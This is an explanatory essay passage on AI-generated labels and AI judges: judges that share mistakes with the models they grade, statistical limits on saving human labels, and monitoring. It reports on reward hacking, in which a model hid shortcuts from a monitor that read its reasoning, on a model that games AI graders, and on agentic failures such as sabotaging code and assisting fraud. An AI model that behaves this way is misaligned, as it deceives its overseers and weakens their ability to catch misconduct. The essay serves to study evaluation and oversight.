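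*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so strictly that they could not return any answer in 22 percent of the runs. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If GPT-6 Astra had also reviewed the write-up, it might well have accepted that finding.

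### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a different model as the judge seems an obvious remedy, so some public leaderboards exclude the judge from their rankings. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough.

They needed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement doesn't work, because two accurate models agree on most questions merely by being right. Suppose each of two models answers 90 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on this share of the questions:

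0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose half of each model's mistakes fall on the same questions. Both are then right on 85 percent and both wrong on 5 percent, which makes 90 percent in all. An existing measure, error consistency, expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Their version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

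Researchers put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once without the options. They used the multiple-choice results to measure how accurate and how similar the models were. Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84.

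Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller model in its own family above the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of the Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

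The more capable judges' scores depended more on accuracy, which is encouraging. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If so, developers will find it harder to choose an independent judge at the same time as people find it harder to spot the mistakes themselves. The models in this study are about two years old, so it can't show how similar current models' mistakes are. Hong's results suggest that self-preference, at least, has not gone away.

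Differences between models also help in training. In 180 runs, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the weaker ones. Mistakes the two models don't share can average out, as with the map that was more accurate than its noisy labels.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Developers can use prediction-powered inference or a similar method to combine an AI judge's grades with a small sample graded by humans, which reduces the number of human labels they need.

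Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

Suppose, for example, that the judge grades a model on yes-or-no questions by answering each question itself and marking the model wrong whenever their answers differ. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the judge is no more accurate overall than the model, it is right in at most half of the disagreements, because the questions on which they agree add equally to both scores. At least half of the answers it marks wrong are therefore correct.

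Suppose the model and the judge each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. The table shows how the result depends on the number of mistakes they share. The last column uses the rule from the surveys, n / (1 − R²), where R² is now the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades.

| Mistakes in common | Wrong answers caught | Right answers marked wrong | Model's score according to the judge | Equivalent of 500 human labels |
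|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 623 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 96% | 540 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but when it makes the same mistakes as the model, it is much less useful and its score is higher. The correct score is 90 percent, which the judge gives only in the second row, where the number of wrong answers it accepts happens to equal the number of right answers it rejects.

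The first row is the best case for a judge of this accuracy. If e is the model's error rate, the best possible R² is:

R² = (½ − e) / (1 − e)

This is 0.44 when e is 0.1 and approaches one half as e approaches zero, so 500 human labels can never be worth more than 1,000. (The proof sets aside judges that are wrong so often that a developer could simply reverse their verdicts.)

A better judge can reduce the need for human labels far more. If it caught 90 of the 100 wrong answers and rejected only ten right ones, 500 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 2,380 would without the judge. But developers most want to grade answers from their newest models, which may be more accurate than any judge they have, so the ceiling matters most for those models.

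*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems treat an AI judge's output as ground truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. It proposes correcting the output with the judge's error rates instead, much as the plankton researchers did. For example, if a judge passes 95 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, and it passes 84 percent of a new model's answers, the corrected share of good answers is 80 percent.

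The judge's error rates must apply to the model being tested. If the judge is more lenient towards a model similar to itself and passes 60 percent of that model's bad answers, the same score of 84 percent means that only 69 percent of the answers are good. The researchers allow for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of answers, but a developer needs human labels in each group to estimate the variation.

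### When the answer key comes from a model

Some evaluations have few human labels for correcting model estimates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 sets of computer code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Model estimates therefore made up 72 percent of the ground truth, compared with 4.2 percent of the population in Mali's census.

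The judge and the labelling model may agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a judge agreed with the experts on nine of the 15 sets, or 60 percent, and with the model on 37 of the other 39, or 95 percent. The overall agreement would be 85 percent, although the experts' scores gave little reason to trust the judge. Publishing the two rates separately would reveal this, as separate columns for counted and modelled people would in a census table. These figures are invented, but the researchers do warn that their agreement rates mostly measure agreement with the calibrated model.

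*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), another study of AI judges, had a small language model decide whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right passage of text. No person audited any scoring decision. The researchers disclose this and advise readers to give more weight to the results that don't depend on that model.

### The shortcuts that Google's model stopped mentioning

An AI-generated label can also become less accurate because developers act on it. In October 2026, Google documented a closely related problem with the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers and monitoring systems read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly.

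*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. But words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored those words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

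Those figures don't directly give the number of shortcuts. If that number also rose by 26 percent, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Most of the fall in hacking-related words would then have come from the model using fewer of them, not from better behaviour.

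In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, Google analysed one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The penalty changed the text, which was the covariate, and what developers cared about got worse. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The nearest equivalent in official statistics is the free metal roof that raises a family's predicted wealth but not its consumption.

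Written reasoning can still be useful. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) count norms around such reasoning among the main achievements of their safety team at Google DeepMind. They believe the team helped move researchers away from the view that it is "often unfaithful". Google's result suggests that it can be a useful signal as long as developers don't train on it. That safeguard may not last, though. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and a model with more control could more easily leave out a shortcut.

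### A model that learns what its judge likes

Training changes an AI model specifically to raise its score, whereas villagers don't rearrange their houses to change a population model's estimate. Nothing guarantees that the AI model's quality rises as much as its score.

Even without training, the highest score tends to exaggerate quality. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and an AI judge scores each one. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring answer will score about 3.5 but have a true quality of only about 1.8. The judge is still useful, since a random answer would have an average quality of 0. But a developer who reported the winning scores would claim about twice the real improvement.

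Training can make this worse, because the judge's errors aren't purely random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists sensitivity to instruction wording and answer order among judges' known faults. If a judge consistently overrates a certain style, training will favour that style. A verifier's errors have a similar effect when it filters training data.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this has already happened to a leading model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. One commentator's impression doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. Hong's figures are consistent with it, because Astra nearly tied with Fable on benchmarks but did much worse when people graded their work. Many other differences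 between the models could also explain that gap.

A model that supplies labels may also have faults beyond ordinary error. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures of frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including mislabelling, sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A satellite model of crop yields can be badly wrong, but its errors don't serve a purpose of its own. The closest case from official statistics is India's old crop cuts, because the people who supplied those figures sometimes had an interest in the result.

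### When a result can settle the question

The comparison with official statistics is weakest where something other than a judge can check the answer. A proof-checking program accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether or not an AI wrote it. Software developers can run a program and see whether it produces the right output. Such checks provide new measurements every time a model is trained, as weather stations do for a forecast. With enough of them, a model can become better than any of its human or AI teachers.

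A test covers only what its designer thought to include, though, so code can pass every test and still fail on other cases. Reward hacking often exploits such gaps. Proof checkers have a narrower version of the problem, because someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. Finding two large primes whose product is a given 200-digit number is very hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. A judge with that advantage may be much more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the limit that Dorner and his co-authors proved doesn't apply.

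Developers can also let the judge gather evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* distinguishes simple judges, which work only from what they receive, from judges that carry out explicit checks. The second kind can open a cited article and observe that a quotation is missing, instead of estimating whether the quotation is real from how plausible it sounds.

People get tired, disagree and misread instructions, so AI-generated labels are sometimes better than human ones. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate AI advice on European executives' decisions, argues that human evaluation is the best method for such open-ended tasks. But it acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. The one AI judge it tested showed biases known from earlier research. An AI judge would at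 least apply similar standards next year if its developer kept it unchanged, but it would also repeat its biases.

AI developers also have some advantages over a statistical office. They can hire experts to grade a random sample of answers in the same week the model produces them, whereas Burkina Faso's enumerators could not enter a commune under attack. They can also train the same model twice under different conditions, as Google's comparison shows, while no government can rerun a decade with a different population model. A company that relies on AI-generated labels without checking them has usually chosen to save money or time, since it could still afford expert grading for many kinds of question.

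### When no result arrives

The comparison is strongest for work that nobody can easily check, such as business strategy, medical advice to patients who never report back, or a proposal for research that nobody carries out. If the judge shares the model's mistakes, wrong answers get high scores, and no later event reveals the errors. Adding more AI judges helps little if they share those mistakes, just as agreement among the poverty models did not make them right about Afghanistan.

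Monitoring is especially vulnerable because a missed case looks the same as good behaviour. Suppose an AI monitor reads records of 10,000 tasks and flags 40. Staff examine those 40 and confirm that 36 contain real misconduct, so the monitor appears to be 90 percent accurate. That figure doesn't cover the other 9,960 records, which staff didn't examine. If one in 100 of them contains misconduct, the monitor has missed about 100 cases and caught only 36.

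Staff also need to read a random sample of the records that the monitor passed, just as an aid agency that surveys only the villages its model is unsure about needs to survey a random sample of the rest. If one in 100 of the passed records contains misconduct, a random sample of 300 will include at least one such record about 95 percent of the time.

This works only if the staff can recognise misconduct when they see it. An enumerator can count the people in a house without understanding a population model, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a long piece of AI-written code contains a hidden flaw, or whether a research plan is subtly misguided. Developers can partly get around this by planting known flaws and counting how many the monitor catches. But people devised the planted flaws, so the monitor may do worse on flaws that another AI system introduced.
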